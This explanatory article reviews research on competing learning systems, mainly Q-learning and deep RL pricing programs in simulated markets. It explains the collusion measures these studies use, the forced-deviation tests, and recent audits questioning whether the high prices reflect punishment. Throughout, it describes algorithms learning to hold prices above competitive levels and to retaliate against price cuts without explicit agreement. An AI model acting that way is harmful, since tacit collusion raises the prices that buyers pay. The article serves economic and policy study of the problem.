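# Competing learning systems in recommendation and markets: collusion, amplification and instability

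## What happens when several learning systems share one market?

Competing learning systems are computer programs that choose prices, bids, trades or recommendations, learn from the results, and share a market with other programs that do the same. For example, a hotel's pricing program raises the rate for a night, records what happens to profit, and uses that to set the next night's rate, while the hotel across the street runs a similar program. Each program's results depend on what the other does. Economists and computer scientists study these systems because together they can produce outcomes that no engineer at any of the firms chose, such as prices above the competitive level, recommendations that drift towards a narrow or exaggerated selection, or behaviour that never settles down.

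*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers commercial uses of reinforcement learning in recommendation, bidding and marketplace pricing, and describes the algorithms as brittle and sensitive to their settings. Much less is public about which firms use which methods. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) notes that companies typically keep the details of their pricing software private, which is partly why it studies simulated markets.

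### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take by trying them and observing the rewards, without being told the right answer. Each reward is a number representing, for example, a profit or a click, and the system's task is to make the total large over time. The situation in which it acts is called the state, and its rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. For a pricing program, the state might be last week's prices, the action this week's price, and the reward this week's profit.

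A bandit algorithm is a simpler learner that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, gives the example of a machine with two levers, each pulled five times. The left lever has paid $10 twice and nothing three times, an average of $4. The right has paid $10 once, an average of $2. The player has ten pulls left and must decide whether to stay with the left lever. Five pulls of each lever are little evidence, and a player who never pulls the right one again won't find out whether its lower average was bad luck.

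Exploration means choosing actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. A common method is to pick the action with the best record most of the time and a random action with some small probability, which usually shrinks as the learner gains experience. Exploration costs money while it lasts, so a learner's performance depends on how well it chooses its experiments. Lattimore and Szepesvári measure this performance by regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by always playing the action that was best in hindsight. If the levers pay $4 and $2 on average, each pull of the right-hand lever adds $2 of regret. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

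Pricing fits the bandit problem quite well, because a seller posts a price to each arriving customer and learns only whether the customer bought. But the standard bandit problem assumes that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options or rewards, and Lattimore and Szepesvári leave strategic opponents to game theory. Both simplifications can fail when there is a second seller, who may respond strategically to today's price and so change what the first seller earns tomorrow.

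### Two sellers

Suppose two sellers offer similar products and have no costs. If they charge p1 and p2, their sales are

q1 = 10 − 2p1 + p2  and  q2 = 10 − 2p2 + p1.

When seller 1 raises its price by 1 it loses two units of sales, and seller 2 picks up one of them.

Seller 1's profit is p1 × q1. For any given p2, the most profitable reply is p1 = (10 + p2)/4. Each seller's price is the most profitable reply to the other's only when both charge 10/3, or about 3.33. Each then sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2. These prices form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no participant can gain by changing only its own. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price when the pricing game is played once. It is well above cost, which is zero here, because the products are not perfect substitutes.

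If the two sellers acted as one firm, they would charge 5, the monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit. Each would sell 5 units and earn 25. But 5 is not an equilibrium when the game is played once, because a seller whose rival charges 5 does best by charging 3.75, which earns it 28.1 and leaves the rival with 18.8. The rival's best reply to 3.75 is 3.44. If the sellers kept responding in turn, prices would fall to 3.36, then 3.34, and converge to 3.33.

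Any price above 3.33 in this market is a supracompetitive price, whatever caused it. Researchers use two scales to express how far above it is:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

Both are 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. In between they can differ a good deal.

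| Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 | Collusion index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.17 | 4.17 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.75 | 5 | 28.1 | 18.8 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

When the price is halfway between its competitive and monopoly levels, the sellers already earn three quarters of the extra profit, because profit flattens out as the price nears the monopoly level. The result is similar under the more realistic demand curve that most simulations use, where *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports a profit gain of 0.70 at the halfway price. That paper calls the profit gain the "Collusion Index", but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses the same name for the measure based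 on price. Two papers can therefore report quite different values of the "Collusion Index" for identical behaviour.

### The Q-learning rule

The calculation of best replies used the demand equations. A learning program has no such equations, only its own record of rewards. Q-learning, a method from 1989 that most of the pricing simulations use, keeps an estimate of long-run reward for every action in every state and updates one estimate at a time. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

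Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s is the state and a is the action the program took in it. Q(s, a) is the estimate of everything the program will earn from then on if it acts well afterwards. After acting, the program receives the reward r and moves to a new state, s′. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new information gets. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the value today of one unit of reward next period. The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate.

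Take seller 1's program with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both sellers charged 5 last period, and the program now tries 3.75. Its current estimate for that action is 240. (For scale, earning 25 in every period for ever is worth 250 at this discount factor, and earning 22.2 for ever is worth 222.) The cut brings in 28.1. Suppose the best estimate in the new state, where seller 1 has just charged 3.75 and seller 2 has charged 5, is 222. The new estimate is

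0.9 × 240 + 0.1 × (28.1 + 0.9 × 222) = 238.8.

So the estimate for cutting the price falls, even though the cut earned more than the 25 that a price of 5 would have earned. If the best estimate in the new state had been 250, the result would have been 241.3 and the estimate would have risen. Whether the system learns to favor price cuts depends on what follows them, which depends on seller 2.

The method is slow because it updates only one entry per period. The simulations by Calvano and colleagues used 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, which gives 225 states and 3,375 entries, and the program has to update each one many times.

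### Why several learners face a moving problem

A Q-learning program that is alone in its market converges to the correct values if there are finitely many states and actions, it keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rate is suitably chosen. The proof assumes a stable environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same chances of each reward and each next state.

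A second learner removes that stability. In the two-seller market, seller 1 earns a profit of 25 at a price of 5 when seller 2 also charges 5. If seller 2 cuts its price to 3.75, seller 1's profit falls to 18.8, and if seller 2 then goes to 3.33, it falls to 16.7, even though seller 1's price and the demand equations haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change purely because other agents have updated, while its own policy and the objective environment stay fixed. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the moving target problem, since the best policy for one agent changes whenever another agent's policy does. Exploration makes the problem worse, because one program's random experiments add noise to the other's data.

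Most research on pricing algorithms uses independent learners, which each learn from their own rewards and treat the others as part of the environment. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) illustrates a drawback of this approach with a small experiment on routing data packets. An agent at one node of a network converged faster and performed better when it was the only learner than when a second agent was also learning at another node.

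When several systems learn at once, convergence is no longer guaranteed, though it often still happens. Zhang and colleagues note that independent learners may fail to converge in theory yet perform satisfactorily in practice, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with modest tuning they are a strong baseline in some cooperative tasks. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as an open question which assumptions make several Q-learners converge, and what they converge to.

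Theorists have proved that learning converges in some special cases. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain independent learners reach a Nash equilibrium if one of them takes much smaller learning steps than the other. Pricing is not that kind of game, since both sellers earn more at a price of 5 than at 3.33. Decentralized Q-learning, a modified version of Q-learning, converges in games where, from any starting point, some sequence of one-at-a-time improvements leads to an equilibrium. Some simple pricing games have this property.

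Even when learning systems converge to an equilibrium, the price buyers pay depends on which equilibrium they reach. When sellers meet repeatedly and remember past prices, each seller's strategy is a policy that sets a price for every remembered history, and there can be many equilibria among these policies. In a market with three possible prices and a memory of one period, Eschenbaum and Meylahn list 101 equilibria that arise as the discount factor varies. Play leads mainly to the competitive price in 28 of them, the halfway price in 48 and the monopoly price in 25.

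Regret can also help predict how independent learners will behave. In a repeated game with no state carried over between periods, if each learner's average regret falls to zero, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint play in which no player would have gained by switching to one fixed action throughout. It is a looser condition than Nash equilibrium, but it still rules out some outcomes in the two-seller market. If both sellers charge 5 for 100 periods, each accumulates regret of about 312, because charging 3.75 would have earned 3.1 more per period against the rival's actual prices. Learners with vanishing regret therefore cannot both stay at 5. However, regret is calculated with the rival's past prices held fixed, and a real rival might have responded to the cut.

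Much less is known once actions also change the state. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves that, under a standard conjecture about computational difficulty, no method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem can accurately approximate even coarse correlated equilibria in every such game when the players learn independently. It also gives an algorithm that finds these approximations in somewhat more than polynomial time. These results concern the hardest games in a very broad class, and a market with two sellers may be far easier. Even so, they mean that anyone who wants to know what a given pair of algorithms will do usually has to run them.

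### Recommenders as learners

A recommender, the program that decides which videos, products or posts a user sees, fits the same scheme. Its actions are items and its rewards are clicks, views or purchases. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that engineers at Pinterest built with Q-learning and tested on a video platform. The state combines a profile of the user with the most recent items shown and the user's reactions to them. The action is the next item to show, chosen from a pool of up to hundreds of millions. The reward is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of various reactions. The program explores in a simulator, which the team derived from an existing recommendation model, because random experiments would spoil the experience of real users. In a live test against the conventional method, it raised the number of videos watched for more than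 ten seconds by 15.81%.

The firm chooses the reward, and a recommender rewarded only for revenue will learn different behavior from one also rewarded for user satisfaction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025), also from Pinterest, describes a system whose reward combines estimated revenue with estimated value to the user. The developers also tested a version without the user-value estimate.

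Competing recommenders affect each other through their users. People have limited time, so when one service improves, some users leave its rivals, and the same recommendation on a rival service gets fewer clicks than it did last month. Each service is therefore again learning about a moving target. Unlike in the pricing example, a recommender's choices also determine what data it gets. Lattimore and Szepesvári observe that if Netflix never recommends a certain film, few people will watch it and data about it will stay scarce. Competition makes data scarcer still, because a service collects no new reactions from users who have left.

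### Collusion, amplification and instability

Collusion, in the broad sense, means that competing sellers end up charging more than the competitive price and share in the extra profit, as when two pricing programs both settle at 5 in a market whose competitive price is 3.33. Amplification is a feedback loop in which a system's output changes the behaviour it learns from, so that an initial tendency grows. For example, a recommender shows a viewer slightly more thrillers, the viewer's history fills up with them, and the recommender then shows even more. Instability is behaviour that never settles, as when two pricing programs keep revising their prices in response to each other.

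Economists often use "collusion" more strictly. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who holds that collusion requires "a reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices high, and that high prices alone are not enough. When independent programs arrive at such a scheme without any agreement between them, they are tacitly colluding in this strict sense.

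The two-seller market shows why the distinction matters. With the discount factor still at 0.9, staying at 5 for ever is worth 250 to each seller. If seller 2 always charges 5, seller 1 could cut its price to 3.75 and earn 28.1 in every period, worth 281 in total. If its program stays at 5 anyway, it has failed to find a better policy, and the high price is a kind of mistake. But if seller 2 responds to any cut by charging 3.33 for ever, seller 1 gets 28.1 once and 22.2 in each later period, worth 228 in total, so it does better to stay at 5. A temporary punishment can also deter the cut if it lasts long enough. If both sellers charge 3.33 for one period and then return to 5, the cut is worth 250.6, slightly more than staying at 5. If they charge 3.33 for two periods, it is worth only 248.4.

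Buyers pay 5 whether the price is high because the algorithms learned badly or because each seller would punish a cut, but the two kinds of high price may not last equally long. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, so high prices caused by such failures should not last. When punishment holds the price up, neither seller gains by cutting, so the price can stay high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make the same distinction in law, treating prices defended by retaliation as a cartel and prices that are merely high as an artefact of the learning process. Price records look the same in both cases until one seller cuts its price.

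## Do pricing algorithms that learn independently end up above competitive prices?

In simulated markets, pricing programs that use Q-learning usually settle on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody instructs them to cooperate and they exchange no messages. Other learning algorithms give more mixed results. It is less clear whether this would happen in a real market, because the programs need a very long time to learn and, in most simulations, only face the rival they trained with.

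In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak studied Q-learning programs in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The programs produced less than in the Nash equilibrium of the game played once, so the price was higher. But Calvano and colleagues point out that programs that had no memory of past output, or gave no weight to future profit, produced even less. Threats of later punishment can't influence such programs, so the high prices may have come from poor learning.

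### The standard experiment

Calvano and colleagues set up a market in which they could check for poor learning directly. Two firms with the same costs sell similar products, and firm 1's sales are

q1 = e^((a − p1)/μ) / [ e^((a − p1)/μ) + e^((a − p2)/μ) + 1 ].

Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Economists call this logit demand and often fit it to real industries. Customers can buy from firm 1, firm 2 or neither, and the 1 in the denominator represents buying from neither. The parameter a is the quality of the products, and μ measures how different they are. When μ is small, a small price difference leads many customers to switch to the cheaper firm. With a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The 15 possible prices are evenly spaced between 1.43 and 1.97.

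Each program has a one-period memory and a discount factor of 0.95. Its starting estimates would be correct if the rival priced at random. In period t it picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. In the main setting the learning rate is 0.15 and β is 0.000004, so the probability of a random price halves about every 173,000 periods. With this β, random choices alone update each entry in a program's table about 20 times.

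Convergence isn't guaranteed, so the researchers counted a session as converged once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods in a row, and they stopped any session that reached a billion periods. They tested a grid of 100 learning rates and 100 values of β, running 1,000 sessions for each combination. Nearly all sessions converged. At the midpoint of the grid, convergence took 850,000 periods on average.

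### Prices after training

The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the grid. In the main setting it was 0.85, so each firm earned about 44% more than it would have at the competitive price. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price.

| Prices after convergence (main setting) | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Share of these that were Nash equilibria |
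|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, same for both firms | 28% | 0.87 | 69% |
| Constant, different for each firm | 37% | 0.86 | 66% |
| Cycle of two periods | 24% | 0.85 | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 0.79 | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 0.85 | 51% |

More than a third of the sessions ended in price cycles. These sessions still count as converged because the rule only requires the programs' policies to stop changing. If both programs charge 1.82 after a period at 1.78, and 1.78 after a period at 1.82, prices alternate forever under fixed policies. Calvano and colleagues suggest that some of the two-period cycles occur because the price the programs would otherwise settle on is not on their list, so they alternate between prices around it.

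The last column counts the sessions in which each program's policy was a best reply to the other's, judged only at the prices the two programs went on charging. Sessions that missed this standard usually missed it by little, and on average, switching to the best reply would have raised a program's long-run profit by only 0.2%. The policies were less well optimized for price combinations that did not come up in normal play, and they were very rarely best replies in all 225 states. Still, the programs could hardly have earned more against the rivals they had, so gross mistakes don't explain the high prices.

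### Programs with no future or no memory

If high prices depend on the threat of lower prices later, they should fall when the programs give little weight to the future. In the two-seller market, the threat to charge 3.33 forever deters a cut from 5 to 3.75 only if the discount factor is at least 0.53. In the logit market, the equivalent threshold is about 0.40. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor, the profit gain fell smoothly, to 0.16 when the factor was 0.35. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. Waltman and Kaymak had found the opposite pattern.

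Even that 0.16 may come partly from the list of prices. If the sellers in the two-seller market could charge only whole numbers, both charging 4 would be a Nash equilibrium of the game played once, because neither would earn more by moving to 3 or 5. The profit gain would then be 0.64. The list of 15 prices is much finer, but it can still produce a profit gain of about 0.12 if the programs settle on the nearest available price above the competitive one.

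Contrary to the theory, the profit gain rises again slightly as the discount factor falls below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues think this happens because a lower discount factor also gives new rewards more weight in each update, which disrupts learning while the rival is still experimenting a lot. They also tested what happened when they forced one algorithm to cut its price, and the rival usually responded by cutting its own.

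### More firms and less regular markets

Theory predicts that collusion is harder when there are more firms or when the firms differ from each other. Calvano and colleagues changed several features of the market, one at a time, and kept the learning rate and exploration from their main setting.

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
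| One firm's unit cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Moderate random shifts in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random shifts in demand | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Products are perfect substitutes | above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |

The fall in profit gain with three and four firms is probably due in part to incomplete learning. The table of estimates grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, three firms reached a profit gain of nearly 0.75. In older laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more. In some later experiments, however, three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs.

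Unequal costs had a smaller effect than theory might suggest. The programs still coordinated, but the less efficient firm got a disproportionate share of the extra profit. Joint profit would have been higher if the more efficient firm had sold more. Entry and exit disrupted coordination the most. Fewer than 10% of those sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, and a firm could often profit by cutting its price.

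Real markets combine several of these complications. Calvano and colleagues also left out lasting changes in one firm's costs. A rival that lowers its price may be undercutting, or its costs may have fallen, and a program without data on those costs can't directly distinguish the two.

### Taking turns

In the standard experiment, both firms set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, argues that real programs are unlikely to update simultaneously, and simulates two Q-learning programs that take turns. Each price stays fixed for two periods. The program whose turn it is looks only at the rival's current price, so with 15 possible prices it would have 225 Q-table entries to learn instead of 3,375.

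When Klein's programs had few prices to choose from, they often reached equilibria with high prices and punishments for undercutting. With more prices, they increasingly produced Edgeworth cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them jumps back to a high price and the decline starts again. These cycles were generally not equilibria, so at least one program could have done better by changing its strategy. The average price was still above the competitive level.

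Calvano and colleagues doubt that fixed prices are a realistic assumption, because software can change a price quickly. They add that committing to a price may itself make coordination easier. But the two designs err in different directions, and both produced high prices.

### Other learning algorithms

Tabular Q-learning is old and simple, and a firm buying pricing software today might get something quite different. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares it with two methods that use neural networks. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table with a network that estimates the values, so one observation also changes the estimates for similar situations. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy itself in small steps. The comparison covers a market with logit demand and two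 markets with identical products, one of them with limits on how much each firm can produce.

Tabular Q-learning produced the highest and most widely spread prices. Programs with higher learning rates consistently earned more than those with lower rates. DQN and PPO generally ended closer to the competitive price, and pairing one with the other made high prices even less likely. When Deng and colleagues ran these newer methods against Q-learning programs that had already finished training, the newer methods soon earned more. This counts against the common worry that sophisticated algorithms will learn to collude better than simple ones.

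However, results for the same algorithm can differ a lot between studies. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) reports that PPO reached profit gains above 0.80 within about 5,000 periods in the logit market. It charged high prices whatever the rival did, which a better opponent could easily exploit. Deng and colleagues also included a logit market, so the type of demand can't fully explain the difference. We can therefore tell little about the prices a firm using PPO will charge unless we also know the settings and the training procedure.

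### How long learning takes

The most common practical objection to the Q-learning results is that learning takes too long. Each period has to last long enough for customers to react to the new prices, or the program learns nothing from its profit. Frick bases the period length on the German retail petrol market, where prices change about once an hour. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, use Amazon's 15-minute price updates.

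| Learning process | Periods | With hourly prices | With 15-minute prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning from scratch, midpoint of the grid | 850,000 | 97 years | 24 years |
| Trained Q-learning programs adapting to a new rival | about 40,000 | 4.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Soft actor-critic from scratch | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 1.4 years |

No firm would wait 97 years for its algorithm to converge, and costs, products and competitors would change long before then. Calvano and colleagues reply that buyers would be affected well before convergence. In their main setting, profits soon exceeded what competitive pricing with random exploration would have produced, though only slightly at first.

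If a period lasts an hour, a discount factor of 0.95 also makes the algorithms more impatient than most firms are, because profit earned at the same time tomorrow counts for only 29% as much as profit earned now. A realistic hourly discount factor would be very close to 1, and Q-learning works badly there, as Calvano and colleagues saw when their algorithms' profit gains started to fall.

Frick therefore tried a faster method, soft actor-critic, in a form that maximises average profit and needs no discount factor. It uses one neural network to choose prices and another to estimate their value. It can choose any price within a range, and what it learns about one price carries over to nearby prices. It can also explore less in situations where the best price is already clear. Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each in essentially the same market as Calvano and colleagues.

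This was about twenty times faster than the roughly one million periods Frick treats as typical of Q-learning, but the prices were much lower. The profit gain averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Two firms picking prices at random would have reached 0.40, so the average alone is weak evidence of successful coordination. The stronger evidence is that a one-period price cut would have been unprofitable in 36% of tests. With three firms, the average profit gain was about 0.25. With four, a sizeable share of price cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods.

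Other ways of speeding up learning can eliminate the high prices. Frick cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), whose programs used economic theory to estimate what every possible price would have earned and updated all the estimates each period. The programs learned much faster, and their prices typically converged to the competitive level.

### Training before deployment

A firm could also avoid the wait by training its program in a simulator, where Calvano and colleagues needed only a few seconds of computing time per session. But coordination depends on the partner. A chess program can use most of what it learned in training against any opponent, whereas two pricing programs trained separately may have settled on different prices and different responses to a price cut.

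Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners and switched off random exploration. The average profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, although it ended somewhat lower than before. Training in a simulator therefore saves time, but the programs still have to learn a lot in the real market.

Firms may not choose such programs, however, because a program that cooperates readily may be easy to exploit. Luo and colleagues modeled this choice as a game. They ran 500 training sessions to obtain 1,000 Q-learning policies, and sorted them by how well they had colluded with their training partner and how well they performed against an opponent built to exploit them. Each firm then chose a type of policy and a learning rate, and its program played 10,000 rounds against an unfamiliar rival, which would take a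 little over three months if prices were set every 15 minutes.

When both firms had a unit cost of 1, the researchers found an equilibrium in which both chose a high learning rate and policies that colluded well in training but were easy to exploit. The profit gain was about 0.70. In another equilibrium, where firms mixed these policies with more robust ones, it was around 0.50. Prices therefore stayed high after the change of partner, even though each firm chose its program purely for its own profit.

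These results depended on the setup, though. The profit gain was lower when play was shorter or when the programs started with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn. When both firms' unit costs were 0.8, the only pure-strategy equilibrium was for both to choose a very low learning rate and policies that had colluded little in training.

Unequal costs made the biggest difference. When Luo and colleagues set unit costs at 1 and 0.8, the low-cost firm did best with a policy that priced competitively and adapted very little, and collusion broke down. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.76 with a much larger cost gap, but their two programs had the same settings and had learned together from the start. Luo and colleagues let each firm pick the program that suited its own costs, and the low-cost firm had little reason to pick one that cooperated.

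## Do the algorithms punish price cuts, or do high prices have another cause?

When researchers force one trained Q-learning program to cut its price, its rival usually cuts too, and a few periods later both prices are back where they were. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, which would make the high prices tacit collusion in the strict sense. Later studies have reproduced the pattern but cast serious doubt on that interpretation. Rivals also cut prices after a forced price rise, trained programs could usually earn more by deviating in a cleverer way, and prices can end up high even when the programs can't see each other's prices.

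### The forced-deviation test

Calvano and colleagues ran the forced-deviation test on 1,000 trained pairs in their logit market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. After prices settled, they forced one program for a single period to charge whatever would earn it the most in that period, then let both programs follow their learned policies again. The rival's price fell in the next period and then rose gradually. In most cases, prices recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price ended up worse off, typically by 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

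Several results support calling the rival's response punishment. When prices had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both programs went below the price set by that cut, which Calvano and colleagues argue wouldn't happen if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point. Harsher responses went with higher profits across different learning rates and amounts of exploration (a correlation of 0.76). High prices mostly disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future.

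However, a seller may lower its price after a rival's cut without making any threat. In the two-seller market, a seller that always maximised its immediate profit would lower its price from 3.75 to 3.44 if its rival cut from 5 to 3.75. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) estimated that, for similar programs, these profit-maximising replies accounted for a third to a half of what the test would count as punishment where the rival could see the cut.

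### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), a follow-up to their original study, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call collusion genuine when the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious when the programs have merely failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. They argue that the outcome depends largely on how the programs explore.

The original programs explored by choosing random prices, less and less often as training went on. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used a different method, optimistic initialisation, in which all the starting estimates are far too high and the program always picks the price with the highest estimate. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so that price's estimate falls and the program moves to another. It explores without randomness, but stops exploring once the estimates look roughly right.

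Calvano and colleagues compared random exploration with optimistic initialisation in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. They first tested programs with no memory. These can't retaliate against a price cut, so any price well above cost had to be a mistake. With random exploration, prices almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With optimistic initialisation, they ended up much higher. The same difference appeared when the programs remembered the last prices but gave almost no weight to future profit.

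With random exploration, programs that had a memory and gave enough weight to the future earned more than 80% of monopoly profit, and the forced-deviation test showed the usual drop and recovery. The 2023 paper therefore classifies these high prices as genuine collusion. Their dependence on the weight given to the future is good evidence for this, but the rest of the case relies on the forced-deviation test.

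### A pair of policies that passes the test by accident

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show that the drop and recovery can occur when the high price isn't an equilibrium. They reduce the logit market to two prices, a high one of 1.92 and a low one of 1.47, and consider these two policies:

| Prices last period | Firm 1 now charges | Firm 2 now charges |
|---|---|---|
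| Both high | High | High |
| Firm 1 low, firm 2 high | Low | Low |
| Firm 1 high, firm 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

A price cut by firm 1 triggers what looks just like punishment, but a cut by firm 2 does not. If we force firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The cut raises firm 1's profit from 0.338 to 0.368 for one period but lowers it to 0.223 in the next, so firm 1 loses overall if its discount factor is above 0.27. When firm 2 cuts its price, firm 1 does not respond, so firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 in every period instead of 0.338.

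Forcing a cut on firm 2 as well would have exposed this pair. But 15 prices allow far more ways to deviate, and den Boer and colleagues argue that researchers should at least also test price rises and permanent changes.

They also ran 1,000 simulations of Q-learning with the two prices. Both firms ended up charging the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of the simulations reached an equilibrium in which each firm would punish a price cut. In most of those, both firms had learned win-stay-lose-shift, a policy that charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. More than half of the simulations ended in policies that were not equilibria. So a substantial share of the high prices did not depend on punishment, though some did.

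### The audit of 1,024 pairs

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published a much larger test of the punishment interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs for two million periods each in the market from the 2020 study, then switched off learning and exploration. The average collusion index was 0.67. They also forced one program in each pair to cut its price for one period, and the results resembled those of earlier tests. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98%, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

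Next they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. This gives the rival more customers, so the rival has no reason to deter it. Yet in 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, before prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier, in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward-Punishment Schemes*. Calvano and colleagues reply that this can still be genuine collusion, because some textbook punishment strategies also respond to every departure from the agreed price, including increases. But they call it puzzling that programs would learn such a strategy by trial and error.

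The audit offers a simple explanation for why rises and cuts have the same effect. With learning off, last period's two prices determine the next two, so each pair follows a fixed route through its 225 states until it reaches a repeating pattern. In 914 pairs (89%), all 225 starting points led to the same pattern, so prices in these pairs will recover from any disturbance, whether a rise or a cut. Even pairs of programs with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs.

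This makes the recovery weak evidence for punishment, but it doesn't rule punishment out. Calvano and colleagues noticed in 2020 that 92% of their sessions returned to the same prices from every state, and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Two firms playing win-stay-lose-shift also return to the high price from every state, and den Boer and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium with real punishment if the firms are patient enough.

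### Better ways to deviate

The more serious problem is that the forced-deviation test only checks whether a single price cut, followed by a return to the old policy, is profitable. Such a cut can be unprofitable even when a longer plan would be profitable.

For example, suppose seller 2 in the two-seller market responds to a cut by charging 3.33 for one period and then returns to 5, whatever seller 1 charged in the meantime. If seller 1 cuts to 3.75 once and goes straight back to 5, it earns 28.1, then 16.7, and then 25 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 245.6, less than the 250 from never cutting. But seller 1 could charge 3.75 whenever seller 2 is at 5, and 3.33 whenever seller 2 is at 3.33. It would then earn 28.1 and 22.2 in alternating periods, which is worth 253.3.

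Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan for each program against its actual partner, taking all of the partner's responses into account. Following that plan would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already using their best plans in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The punishment was enough to deter a single price cut but not a well-planned series of them, and the programs had never tried the better plans.

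This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, where the average loss from not playing the best reply was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only changes to one price at a time, after which the program returned to its old policy. Training may also matter, since their programs trained for a fixed time with regular restarts, while the original ones trained until their policies stopped changing. When they retrained five pairs by the original rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. This suggests that training explains part of the gap, but five pairs is a small sample.

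The researchers also matched each program with a scripted rival that charges a cooperative price until it is undercut, then charges the competitive price forever. 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods. The programs' tables were large enough to hold a better policy, since the researchers wrote working punishment rules by hand in tables of the same size.

The proposed explanation is that exploration fades too early. As the programs converge, they try fewer combinations of prices, and their estimates for the others are based on a few old observations. If so, a longer list of prices should weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration must cover more combinations. The collusion index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200.

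The audit covers only one algorithm, one demand curve and one discount factor, and neural-network methods might learn real punishment. It also covers only programs that have stopped learning, and a firm that left learning switched on might eventually find a profitable deviation.

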